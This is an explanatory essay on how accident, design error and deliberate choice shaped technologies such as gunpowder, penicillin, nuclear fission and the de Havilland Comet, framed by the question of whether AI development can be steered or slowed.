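# Accident, Error and Deliberate Control in the History of Technology, and What They Suggest about AI

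## What it means to steer a technology

Technologies take shape through a mixture of planning and accident. Some began as discoveries nobody was looking for. Others did harm that their makers noticed only after millions of people were using them, and a few met deliberate resistance from governments or from the scientists who could have built them. People have long disagreed about how much of this they can control. Technological determinists hold that physics and incentives fix the path a technology takes, with little room for choice. But the historian Alex Roland argues in a 2016 book, cited in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that the development of military technologies is not inevitable. The economist Dani Rodrik, in Project Syndicate's *Technology for All*, attributes the direction of technological change to moral frames, incentives and power.

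Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the dispute practical. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called on AI companies to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that the heads of two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, agreed. US President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which Anthropic said that slowing the technology would probably be good "if it were possible", but whether it is possible is the harder question.

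An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, often many billions. Developers write a training program that sets these numbers, rather than rules for answering questions. The training program shows the model an enormous quantity of text and has it predict which fragment of a word comes next. After each guess, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. In later stages, people or other programs score the model's answers or check whether the code it wrote runs, and the training program adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

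In ordinary software, a programmer can usually point to the line that produced a result, but a trained model has no such line. Its developers choose the examples and the rewards, then have to test the model to learn how it behaves. A company can therefore build a model entirely on purpose and still be surprised by it. This is one reason the question "is anyone steering AI?" has to be split into narrower questions before anyone can answer it.

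### A choice that makes a difference

To steer a technology is to make a deliberate choice that changes the path it would otherwise have taken. A government that forbids a machine nobody intended to build has made a deliberate choice, but it has not steered the technology, because nobody would have built the machine without the ban. If a firm declines to sell a product and a competitor sells the same thing a month later, the firm has changed its own conduct but may have delayed the technology by only a month.

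Nobody can observe how a technology would have developed otherwise, so every claim about steering rests on an estimate. Historians make these estimates by comparing places that made different choices, the years before and after a decision, or inventors who worked without knowing of one another.

British road law is a good example to practise on. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), an essay on an academic blog, traces its history from the Victorian "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a vehicle. Parliament wrote them for steam traction engines, which might frighten horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. When it repealed the rest in 1896, England had a few dozen cars at most. Speed limits of 14 and then 20 miles per hour followed, but motorists largely ignored them, and Parliament abolished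 speed limits in 1931. In 1934, when barely one household in ten owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. A limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas took effect in 1935, and this time the police enforced it, with unmarked cars and more than 75,000 fines in the first calendar year. Road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year.

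The limit that drivers ignored did little to steer the technology. The 1935 limit very probably did steer it, though a single year's figures cannot rule out another cause. Over the following decades, roundabouts, safer cars, better driver training and better medical care brought British road deaths below 2,000 a year, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Economists use "steering" more narrowly. *Steering Technological Progress* is about how to guide innovation towards technologies that raise the demand for labour and create better-paid jobs. In its model, steering brings larger benefits where social safety nets are less efficient, because a state that can cheaply compensate the people a technology harms has less need to change the technology.

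### Five things to steer, four kinds of accident

In 1935 the British parliament was changing one of the side effects of cars, not deciding whether cars should exist. People who argue about controlling technology often misunderstand each other because they have different targets in mind. There are at least five: whether anyone builds the technology, when they build it, which design they choose, what it is used for, and what side effects it has.

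People can sometimes choose when a technology is developed even if they cannot choose whether it is. Biologists paused their own gene-splicing experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975 to work out safe methods, and the research then went on. Design is open to choice wherever several arrangements of parts would do the same job. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) gives the example of the car, which can run on a combustion engine, steam or electricity, and makes the same point about AI, where the design determines what data a system can take in, how much computing it needs and which products can include it. Buyers and legislators shape a technology's uses as much as inventors do; a state may permit explosives in quarries and forbid them in private houses. Side effects tend to become visible once the technology has spread and become expensive to change, a problem known as the Collingridge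 dilemma.

Evidence of control over one aspect of a technology is poor evidence about control over the others. Someone who says that nobody can stop AI is making a claim about whether it gets built, and could be right even if people can still control its design, timing, uses and side effects.

"Accident" also covers at least four different events. In a chance discovery, usually called serendipity, someone looking for one thing finds another and sees its value, as happened with penicillin. In a design error, the product fails to do what its builders intended. In a case of unforeseen harm, the product may work exactly as its makers hoped but injure people in a way they did not expect, sometimes for decades before anyone finds out. In an unplanned use, people use a working product for something its inventor never had in mind.

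The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Testing a product against its specification will catch many design errors, but it will not address new uses that customers invent, and it will catch an unforeseen harm only if somebody thought to test for it. An accident at one point in a technology's history also does not mean that the rest of that history was accidental, as the case of gunpowder shows.

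### Gunpowder

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre (potassium nitrate), sulphur and charcoal. It burns so fast because the nitrate supplies oxygen. Modern black powder is 75 per cent nitrate, 15 per cent charcoal and 10 per cent sulphur, according to *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China*, but early military recipes had very different proportions.

On the usual account, Chinese alchemists made gunpowder, the first explosive, while searching for elixirs that would prolong life or confer immortality. They heated minerals to make these elixirs, and because some of the ingredients were dangerous to heat, they developed a procedure called *fuhuo*, "subduing by fire", which People's Daily describes as a way of taming unstable substances and preventing flash fires. The historian Pan Jixing, the subject of a newspaper profile by Zhou (2016), concluded that alchemists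 of the Tang dynasty (618–907) discovered gunpowder unintentionally while using this procedure to make their ingredients safer.

*The guns of Kaifêng-Fu* (Needham, 1979), a London lecture by the biochemist and historian Joseph Needham, quotes a recipe that may date from about 650. The alchemist grinds together equal weights of sulphur and saltpetre, puts them in a pot sunk in the ground, and adds three charred pods of the soap-bean tree. Needham thought that the experimenter was trying to make something like potassium sulphate, a stable salt, and had added the pods for some different reason. The charred pods supplied carbon, the missing ingredient of gunpowder.

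A later Taoist text, which Needham placed mostly in the eighth or ninth century, shows that alchemists had learned about the danger by experience. Its writer lists thirty-five elixir recipes as wrong or dangerous and describes people who died after swallowing preparations of mercury and lead. The writer also says that some alchemists had heated sulphur, saltpetre, honey and realgar (an arsenic mineral) together, and that the mixture flared up, scorched their hands and faces and burned down their houses. The writer was warning other alchemists about a workshop hazard, and the warning did not keep the mixture out of use. By 919 soldiers had a gunpowder fuse for lighting a flamethrower.

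Luck played a smaller part in this discovery than the burning houses suggest. Needham points out that Chinese workers had been improving the collection and purification of saltpetre since about 500, some seven centuries before anyone in the Islamic world or Europe knew the substance. They could identify it by its purple flame. Alchemists had a supply of good saltpetre and were heating it with one ingredient after another, so somebody was likely to add a source of carbon eventually and make the discovery without intending to.

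Turning the mixture into a gun took far longer, and the work was deliberate throughout. The early powder was low in nitrate and burned with a whoosh instead of exploding. By about 950 soldiers had the fire lance, a bamboo tube of powder on the end of a spear that threw flames for some five minutes. Simple bombs were in use by about 1000, a military manual of 1044 contained recipes, and the Song dynasty ran a government bureau to make the powder. The defenders of Kaifeng fired "thunder bombs" at a besieging army in 1126. Makers built larger tubes, added scrap iron and broken pottery to the charge to fly out with the flames, and began casting the barrels in metal. By about 1230 they had raised the proportion of nitrate enough for the powder to blow up walls. The last step was a projectile that filled the muzzle, so that the powder's full force drove it. Needham dated this true gun to about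 1290, roughly three and a half centuries after the first fire lances and "just on seven centuries" after the first experiments. Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons* (2020) describes a surviving bronze example, 14 inches long, with a serial number and a date equivalent to 1298.

Nobody decided to create gunpowder, at least at the beginning, and nobody seems to have chosen when it would appear. The timing depended on the supply of saltpetre and later on the demands of war. Commanders and officials did choose to put it to military use. The alchemists had not planned this use, but it was hardly strange in China, where armies had been making toxic smoke since the fourth century BC.

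Design is the difficult case because artisans decided on every change to the tube and the powder over centuries, but may still have steered the technology rather little if each change was the obvious next move. Needham calls the step from flamethrower to fire lance "easy and logical", so if one artisan hadn't taken it, another probably would have. Europe can't serve as an independent test of this because it probably got its gunpowder from China, as the first European cannon had the same odd vase shape as Chinese ones.

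Needham argued that gunpowder helped to destroy Europe's military aristocracy, which depended on castles and cavalry, but left the Chinese imperial bureaucracy much as it was. No alchemist or gunner chose either side effect. The contrast also suggests that the same technology can have different social effects in different societies.

Historians dispute much of this. Haw (2013), in *The Mongol Empire*, uses Chinese sources to argue that true guns quite probably existed by 1200, most of a century earlier than Needham's dating. According to an overview from the reference publisher EBSCO, some scholars still credit the gun to Europeans or Arabs. Wang and Qiu (2024) raise a more serious objection, arguing that neither Needham nor the Chinese historian Feng Jiasheng, whose work Needham developed, had enough evidence to date the alchemical texts. They also found that Needham told a conference in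 1944 that gunpowder came from the alchemy of the Han dynasty, which ended in 220, then altered the text of the speech in 1948 before proposing a Tang origin.

*An Experimental Study of Ancient Chinese Gunpowder Recipes* found in laboratory tests that a recipe dated to 808 behaves like a primitive gunpowder, but the date is uncertain. Needham allowed that the text containing the recipe might be as late as the first half of the eleventh century. If the alchemical texts turn out to be later than 919, the earliest recorded gunpowder is military, and the famous story that alchemists discovered it by accident becomes a reasonable guess. Gunpowder's military development would still have been long and deliberate.

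### Why famous stories mislead

Gunpowder also has simpler origin stories. In a European one, a monk grinds the ingredients in a mortar and sets off an explosion. In a Chinese one, a cook slips and drops a bowl of saltpetre on a charcoal fire. Smith (2012), in *The Pre-History of Gunpowder*, doubts both. Gunpowder can withstand a lot of grinding without catching fire, and the cook's story includes no sulphur and doesn't explain why a cook would be carrying saltpetre, an expensive metalworking chemical. No document records how the discovery happened, and the story people now tell is largely a twentieth-century reconstruction. Even the recipes of 1044 seem to have interested no reader until 1917, when a Japanese scholar pointed out their importance, according to a paper summarised in the European Association for Chinese Studies' *EACS-2016. Book of Abstracts* (2016).

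The well-known cases in the history of technology are a biased sample in several ways. People remember accidents that led to something. One of the dangerous mixtures in the Taoist text is famous, while the others, which gave people boils or killed them, are known only to a few specialists. Technologies that somebody quietly decided against leave even less evidence, so successful restraint is probably under-counted too.

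People also have their own reasons for telling a story. Pan, a self-described nationalist, told Zhou that they wanted to leave foreigners with nothing more to say about who invented gunpowder. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the red flag laws, although those laws were written for traction engines and had stopped requiring a flag before the petrol car existed. Supporters of regulation have favourite stories too. Observer recounts how Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a board of ordinary citizens in 1976 to judge gene-splicing research, adopted the safeguards it proposed, and became a centre of the biotechnology industry. It concludes that regulation built the future there. That may be true, but Cambridge also had Harvard, and one city's experience is not enough to separate the effect of the rules from that of the university.

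## Discoveries made by accident

Nobody recorded how gunpowder was first made, but twentieth-century scientists left notebooks, letters and dated papers, so historians can often check how much of a famous accidental discovery was due to chance.

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word serendipity in 1754, after reading a tale about three princes of Serendip who kept discovering things they were not looking for. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) gathered 118 examples, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, and sorted them by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and by what kind of problem the discovery solved.

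One classification divides serendipity into four types, each named after a person. In Walpolian serendipity, someone working on one problem solves another, as when Pfizer tested the drug that became Viagra against angina and learned from the trials that it treated erectile dysfunction. In the Mertonian type, researchers solve the problem they set out to solve, but by a route they did not expect. Charles Goodyear had been trying for years to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. Bushian serendipity, named after the American research administrator Vannevar Bush, begins with no particular problem. Constantin Fahlberg was doing general research on sugar in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which came from saccharin. In the Stephanian type, named after the economist Paula Stephan, the solution comes before the problem.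 Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask in 1903 and saw that the pieces held together because a film of dried cellulose nitrate lined the inside. He later heard about people injured by flying glass in car accidents and used what he had seen to make safety glass.

Accidental discovery is not sharply separated from deliberate research. Goodyear found exactly what he was looking for, so by Walpole's definition of serendipity he was merely lucky, though Merton thought that definition too narrow. Fahlberg's research looks less aimless because a sugar importer was paying for it.

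A little carelessness can also lead to a discovery. Yaqub retells the story of biologists who exposed bacteria to ultraviolet light and counted the survivors. The careful ones always worked under the same lighting and noticed nothing odd. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco sometimes left their plates near a window and sometimes didn't, and they got very different counts. They learned that daylight helps bacteria recover, but only because they could trace the difference to the window.

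### Penicillin

In the familiar story, Alexander Fleming went on holiday in the summer of 1928 and left some plates of *Staphylococcus*, a bacterium that infects wounds, on a bench at St Mary's Hospital in London. A mould spore blew in through the window. When he returned in September, mould was growing on one plate and the bacteria around it had dissolved. In his 1929 paper, Fleming described such a plate and named the active substance penicillin.

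The biology does not fit the story that mould destroyed colonies already grown on Fleming's plate. Blake explains in *The Penicillin Myth* that growing bacteria constantly cut open and rebuild their cell walls, and penicillin disables the enzymes that do the rebuilding, so the cells burst. Most cells in a mature colony are dead or have stopped growing, so penicillin does not affect them. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over fully grown colonies and saw no change. Anyone can reproduce Fleming's plate by growing the mould first and adding the bacteria afterwards, but a trained bacteriologist would not knowingly start with a mouldy plate.

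Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had worked in Fleming's department, proposed in 1970 that the spore may have landed at about the time Fleming added the bacteria, and that Fleming then failed to put the plate in an incubator. *Staphylococcus* grows fastest at 37 °C, while the mould prefers about 25 °C and tolerates the cold better. Hare found that the mould got far enough ahead of the bacteria if the room stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. According to weather records, a heatwave ended on 28 July 1928, and the temperature hardly passed 20 °C for the next nine days.

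Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, offered a less miraculous account in 1989. Fleming had discovered lysozyme, an enzyme that kills some bacteria, after culturing his own mucus during a cold in 1921. Scientific American credits this episode with preparing him to recognise penicillin. For years afterwards, his team tested tears, egg whites, slime and vegetables for lysozyme. Root-Bernstein thinks Fleming tested the mould as another routine sample and was surprised by the result. The first entry on penicillin in Fleming's notebook, dated 30 October, records a planned experiment in which the mould was grown first. On Root-Bernstein's account, Fleming prepared the famous plate later as a demonstration.

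Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's version because it needs fewer coincidences. Dattani (2026), in *Science isn't a series of lucky accidents*, sides with Hare after reading his notes and letters. The two-month gap in the notebook favours Root-Bernstein's version a little, but Fleming did not record everything he did. Neither version requires the spore to have come in through an open window. Fleming first mentioned the open window in 1945, and colleagues said the window was hardly ever open. The spore more probably came up the stairs from a mould laboratory on the floor below.

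Whichever account is right, Fleming did not have a drug, because he could not purify penicillin. According to the Sanger Institute, he stopped studying it in 1931 and offered the mould to anyone who wanted to try to purify it. The London biochemist Harold Raistrick tried but gave up.

Luck played a much smaller part in what followed. At Oxford, the pharmacologist Howard Florey and the biochemist Ernst Chain searched the medical literature for antibacterial substances and came across Fleming's paper. From 1939 they worked with Norman Heatley, who found he could extract penicillin from the mould broth into a solvent and then back into slightly alkaline water, leaving many impurities behind. On 25 May 1940 the team gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

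People need far more penicillin than mice do. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection, who improved for several days. The doctors recovered penicillin from his urine and reinjected it, but the supply ran out and he died. In a later, much larger trial, Ethel Florey, a doctor married to Howard, treated and followed 187 cases of sepsis, according to *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*.

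That summer Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, and learned to grow it throughout stirred, aerated tanks instead of only on the surface of shallow dishes. They collected moulds from around the world to find a more productive strain, and found the best one on a rotten melon from a Peoria market. Other laboratories irradiated its descendants to produce mutants that made still more penicillin. The War Production Board coordinated some twenty companies. American output rose from 21 billion units (about 13 kilograms of pure penicillin) in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion (about four tonnes) in 1945.

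The melon was a lucky find, but the researchers had set up the search that made use of it. Fleming's mould had been available for a decade without becoming a medicine, which suggests that when patients got penicillin depended more on money, chemistry and wartime demand than on the accident.

### Nuclear fission

Fission was also first produced by accident, and it took longer for anyone to notice. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was bombarding a series of elements with neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. A heavy nucleus would usually absorb the neutron and then emit an electron, which turned the atom into the next element in the periodic table. Uranium, element 92, was the heaviest element known. After bombardment it gave off several new kinds of radiation, and the group ruled out every element from uranium down to lead, element 82, as the source of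 one of them. Fermi suggested that they might have made element 93.

Within months, the German chemist Ida Noddack noticed that Fermi's group had ruled out only the elements near uranium. She wrote that they should have compared the product with every known element, since the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She was right, but nobody, including Noddack, tested the suggestion. Physicists had never seen a nucleus lose more than a small fragment, and many of them already distrusted Noddack over an earlier claim to have found element 43. Fermi's group missed another chance when it covered some uranium with aluminium foil to block its natural radiation, because the foil also stopped the large pieces that would have shown the nucleus was splitting.

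For four years laboratories in several countries reported more supposed elements beyond uranium. The Berlin group consisted of the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann and the physicist Lise Meitner, who was of Jewish descent and fled Germany in July 1938. That autumn Hahn and Strassmann found products that behaved like radium, element 88. According to a 1963 article in *Science* that Yaqub quotes, they had asked a clear question, whether neutrons turned uranium into radium, and any answer would have been important.

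To test it, they had to handle an amount of material far too small to see, so they added barium, a chemically similar element, to carry the supposed radium out of solution. They then tried to separate the two by repeated crystallisation, a standard method because radium collects in the crystals faster than barium does. The radioactivity stayed with the barium. In mid-December they repeated the procedure with some genuine radium mixed in, and it separated as it should. The "radium" from the uranium was barium. Barium is element 56, so no sequence of small steps could plausibly have led there from uranium. In their paper, published on 6 January 1939, they reported the chemistry firmly but hesitated to say that the nucleus had split.

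Hahn had already written to Meitner, who discussed the result with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, during a Christmas visit in Sweden. They used a theory that treats a nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by something like surface tension. In a nucleus as large as uranium's, electric repulsion between the protons cancels most of that tension. A neutron could make such a nucleus wobble until it stretched, narrowed in the middle and split.

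They estimated the energy in two ways. The first used the electrical repulsion between the two positively charged fragments. In millions of electronvolts, this energy is 1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ / d, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the numbers of protons in the fragments and d is the distance between their centres in femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre). For barium and krypton, with 56 and 36 protons and centres about 14.5 femtometres apart, it is about 200 million electronvolts. Meitner also worked out that the fragments together would be lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which by Einstein's formula E = mc² corresponds to nearly the same energy. Burning an atom of carbon releases about four electronvolts, so fission releases some fifty million times as much energy per atom.

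Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen on 13 January and named the process after the fission of living cells. Niels Bohr carried the news to America, where several laboratories repeated the experiment before the end of the month.

Nobody had been looking for fission, so its discovery is a good example of Walpolian serendipity. However, it probably did not depend on one lucky day. In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savitch had already found a product of uranium that behaved like lanthanum, element 57, and had failed to explain it. So many groups were bombarding uranium that someone else would very likely have found the answer within a year or two.

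### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking about nuclear energy since 1933. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two, those two could release four, and the reaction would grow by itself. Szilard patented the idea of this chain reaction and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work, and after several failures he had almost given up by December 1938, when Hahn and Strassmann identified the barium.

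The news of fission reached Szilard in the United States in January. A chain reaction would be possible only if a splitting uranium nucleus released spare neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep any such finding from Nazi Germany. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to raise the possibility of withholding results. Fermi, who had moved to New York, thought a chain reaction unlikely and disliked secrecy, but he went along with his colleagues. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University, as did Fermi's group. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print them yet.

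Joliot-Curie and two colleagues, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had also found the neutrons and published in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of the month, Szilard's allies cabled to ask them to hold back further results. British physicists were willing to cooperate. The Paris group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already heard about related work in Washington. The Columbia groups then let their papers appear. On 22 April the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5, but either figure would make a chain reaction look possible. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about the possibility.

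Szilard needed every competing group to agree not to publish, but he had no authority over any of them. The experiment was cheap, whoever published first would get the credit, and most physicists doubted that a weapon was near. He was also trying to keep the second step of a discovery secret when every physics department already knew the first.

Efforts to withhold results were more successful a year later. In June 1940 two American physicists published the discovery of the real element 93. British colleagues protested, and the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee through which American journals agreed to hold back papers on uranium. Szilard had meanwhile persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured less pure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German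 project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the Germans.

By 1940 a war was on, France had fallen, and journal editors had agreed to act together, so secrecy no longer depended on each laboratory's restraint. The secrecy also had a drawback that Szilard had not planned for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

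### How common accidental inventions are

Famous cases such as penicillin and fission cannot show how often inventions happen by accident, so researchers have surveyed inventors. In *The R&D process in the US and Japan*, Nagaoka and Walsh (2009) asked the inventors of inventions with patent filings in the United States, Europe and Japan how each one had come about.

| Origin of the invention | United States | Japan |
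|---|---|---|
| Intended result of an R&D project | about half | about half |
| Expected by-product of R&D | 12% | 23% |
| Unexpected by-product of R&D | 11% | 3.4% |
| Idea came from outside R&D | 11% | 11% |
| No R&D involved | 14% | 11% |

The gap between the countries may partly reflect the kind of research they do. About 24 per cent of the American projects aimed to build general technical knowledge rather than support a particular line of business, compared with 8 per cent of the Japanese projects. In Japan, such projects produced unexpected inventions more than twice as often as work on existing products did. In the United States, the type of project made little difference, so the mix of projects cannot explain the whole gap.

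Few accidental inventions are as important as penicillin. American inventors were less likely to rank an invention among the most valuable tenth if it was an unexpected by-product than if it had any other origin, though in Japan accidental and intended inventions did equally well. In *From accidents to assets*, Grimpe, Hoisl and colleagues studied 8,530 patented inventions in 20 countries. They found that serendipitous inventions were less likely to have a strong technological impact or to become products, but their owners were more likely to earn money by licensing them. This may be because accidental inventions often fall outside the business of the firm that made them. These findings are averages, though, and a few enormous successes could matter more than thousands of ordinary patents.

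Popular articles give a much higher number. Edutopia's *Preparing for Happy Accidents* (2014) repeats a belief that serendipity produced "nearly a third to half of all inventions", without citing a survey. ScienceAlert puts the figure at half and credits Pagan Kennedy's book *Inventology*, which relied on a 2005 survey of patent holders. Kennedy identified it in the *New York Times* as PatVal, a large European survey. *Everything you Always Wanted to Know About Inventors (But Never Asked)* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2006) reports that the PatVal researchers sent inventors questionnaires about 27,531 European patents and got answers on 9,017.

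PatVal is a serious survey, but the popular reading of it is very probably wrong. Nagaoka and Walsh modelled their question about the origin of inventions on PatVal's, and found that about half of the inventions were not the intended result of an R&D project. That half includes by-products that researchers expected, and ideas that engineers or salespeople had while doing their ordinary jobs, which could easily be miscounted as accidents. A production engineer who patents a better way to fasten a part, for example, did not invent it by accident. Only about one invention in nine in the United States, and one in thirty in Japan, was an unexpected by-product.

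Those figures rely on inventors judging their own work, perhaps years later, and some may have preferred to remember their inventions as planned. The surveys also leave out discoveries that nobody patents, including most of those in basic science. An unexpected discovery like fission could lead to hundreds of patents whose inventors all truthfully reported that they got what they were aiming for.

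### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies from the 1960s tried to trace technologies to their sources and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense examined 20 weapons systems and identified about 700 "events", each a piece of research or development that helped make a system better than its predecessor. The analysts classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent came from basic research with no practical aim.

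The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, commissioned a study called TRACES, published in 1968. Its analysts chose five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder, and traced 341 events that led to them. About 70 per cent were "non-mission" research, done for knowledge rather than for an application.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the analysts looked. Hindsight went back about 20 years, to roughly the end of the Second World War, and took earlier science for granted. TRACES went back 50 years or more and found that about nine-tenths of the non-mission research was complete at least ten years before the innovation. A 20-year history of Britain's Calder Hall nuclear power station, which opened in 1956, would include the discovery of fission but not the discovery of the neutron in 1932. A 50-year history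 would include both, along with much of the physics of the atom.

The studies also counted different things. Hindsight looked at what had improved one weapon over the one before it, which favours engineering, while TRACES looked at the knowledge an innovation rested on, which favours science. Each sponsor's own analysts picked a small sample, and the result suited the sponsor. Both results can be true, because engineers aiming at a known goal do most of the work in the last two decades before an innovation, using knowledge produced earlier for other reasons.

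Neither study measured the role of accident. Research without a practical aim can be carefully planned, and researchers working on a practical problem can make a scientific discovery by accident. Bell Laboratories, for example, founded radio astronomy while trying to get rid of hiss on telephone lines. For that reason, Yaqub argues that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

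### Whether chance puts a technology beyond control

Powerful things discovered by accident are harder to control, though not necessarily impossible. A government cannot debate a discovery before it happens if nobody expects it, and cannot make physicists forget one they have read about. Szilard saw the danger of a chain reaction five years early but could not stop the crucial measurement from being published.

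But some things are more likely to be discovered by accident than others. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) describes invention as a search through the possible combinations of physical effects. Even 272 known regularities of nature would give 2²⁷² combinations, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody finds a working technology among that many combinations by pure luck. Fleming had spent years testing substances for their power to kill bacteria, and Hahn and Strassmann were among the few people who could have recognised a trace of barium. Whoever pays for laboratories and decides what they study therefore has some influence over which accidents happen, though not over exactly what is found.

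Deliberate searches can also make a particular accident less important. René Dubos, a microbiologist in New York, searched for soil bacteria that killed other bacteria, and announced an antibacterial substance in 1939, before anyone at Oxford had treated a patient with penicillin. His substance was too poisonous to inject, but a systematic search of soil microbes led Selman Waksman's laboratory to streptomycin in 1943. If Fleming had thrown the mould away, antibiotics would probably still have arrived in the 1940s, though the first important one might have been a different drug, and many people might have died before it was available.

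Turning a discovery into a usable technology leaves more room for choice than the discovery itself, and how much more depends on the work required. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission with equipment that fitted on a table, and other laboratories could repeat the experiment in days. Building a bomb took the United States about two billion dollars and, at the peak, more than 100,000 workers, most of them at plants for separating uranium and making plutonium. No government could have prevented every laboratory from discovering fission, but each could decide whether to pay for the factories. In 1942 the American government decided to pay for them, while the German authorities judged that a weapon would come too late for the war and kept their project small.

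## Design errors and learning from failure

Much of what engineers know about bridges, boilers and aircraft comes from finding out why earlier ones broke. The engineer Henry Petroski made the best-known case for this in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), which treats every design as a hypothesis that the structure will bear its loads. Engineers can't tell how close a bridge came to collapse just because it has stood for fifty years, but when one falls, they know the hypothesis was false and usually discover something nobody had thought to calculate.

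A long run of success can make failure more likely. Sibly and Walker, two British engineers whose work Petroski later drew on, noticed in 1977 that major bridge disasters had come about thirty years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. Engineers kept extending a proven design until an effect that had hardly mattered before destroyed a new bridge. At Tacoma Narrows, wind twisted the slender deck until it broke, four months after the bridge opened.

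People can learn from a failure only if someone notices it, enough survives for anyone to try again, investigators can trace the failure to a cause, and whoever builds the next version hears about it. Noticing the harm may take decades when a chemical injures people slowly.

### The Comet

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It flew so high that the air in its cabin had to be at much higher pressure than the air outside, so the fuselage stretched slightly on every flight and relaxed on landing. Metal that easily bears a load once may break after thousands of repeated loadings, because each one can lengthen a tiny crack, a process called fatigue. The cracks grow fastest where the stress is highest, which in the Comet was at the corners of its squarish windows and hatches.

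De Havilland did more testing than the law required. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the rules called for a test at 1.33 times normal cabin pressure, and the company tested a prototype fuselage at twice normal pressure. In the summer of 1953, when Comets were already in service, regulators began to ask for fatigue tests as well. De Havilland put the same prototype through 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked at a window corner. The aircraft's planned life was 10,000 cycles, so the result looked reassuring.

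It was misleading because of the earlier test. Double pressure had stretched the metal at the window corners so far that it did not spring fully back, and metal stretched this way resists fatigue better. No Comet in service had been stretched like this, so de Havilland's decision to test beyond what the rules required had hidden the flaw from the company.

A Comet broke up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people, and an Indian inquiry blamed a thunderstorm. Another fell into the sea off Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the crash, including the controls, the engines and the wings. They did not think of fatigue in the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March, and sixteen days later a third Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21. This time the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

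The Naples wreck lay more than 3,000 feet down, but Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the Elba wreck was in fairly shallow water. Salvage crews searched for it with underwater television cameras and had recovered 70 per cent of it by the end of August. Meanwhile, investigators submerged a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. Because water hardly compresses, a rupture would not blow the cabin apart as it would if the cabin were filled with air, so they could see where the rupture began.

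| Fuselage | Pressure cycles before it failed |
|---|---|
| Prototype, after the double-pressure test | 16,000 |
| Aircraft in the water tank | 3,060 (1,230 in flight, 1,830 in the tank) |
| Aircraft lost off Elba | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 |

The fuselage in the tank split at the corner of an escape hatch window. Investigators used a model to work out where the pieces of the Elba aircraft would have landed if it had failed in a similar way. They searched there and within hours found a section of cabin roof with clear signs of fatigue. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* reproduces the official findings, which were that the cabin had failed first and in the same basic way as the one in the tank. The explanation for the Naples crash is based on its resemblance to the Elba crash, and the official cause of the Calcutta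 crash is still the storm.

From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Designers also changed their approach. The Comet was a "safe-life" design, whose makers estimated how long each part would last and planned to repair or replace it before then. Boeing and others preferred "fail-safe" designs, in which other parts take over the load if one cracks. But in 1977 part of a Boeing 707's fail-safe tail broke off because of fatigue, and regulators moved to the present standard, under which designers assume that cracks will occur and schedule inspections to find them in time.

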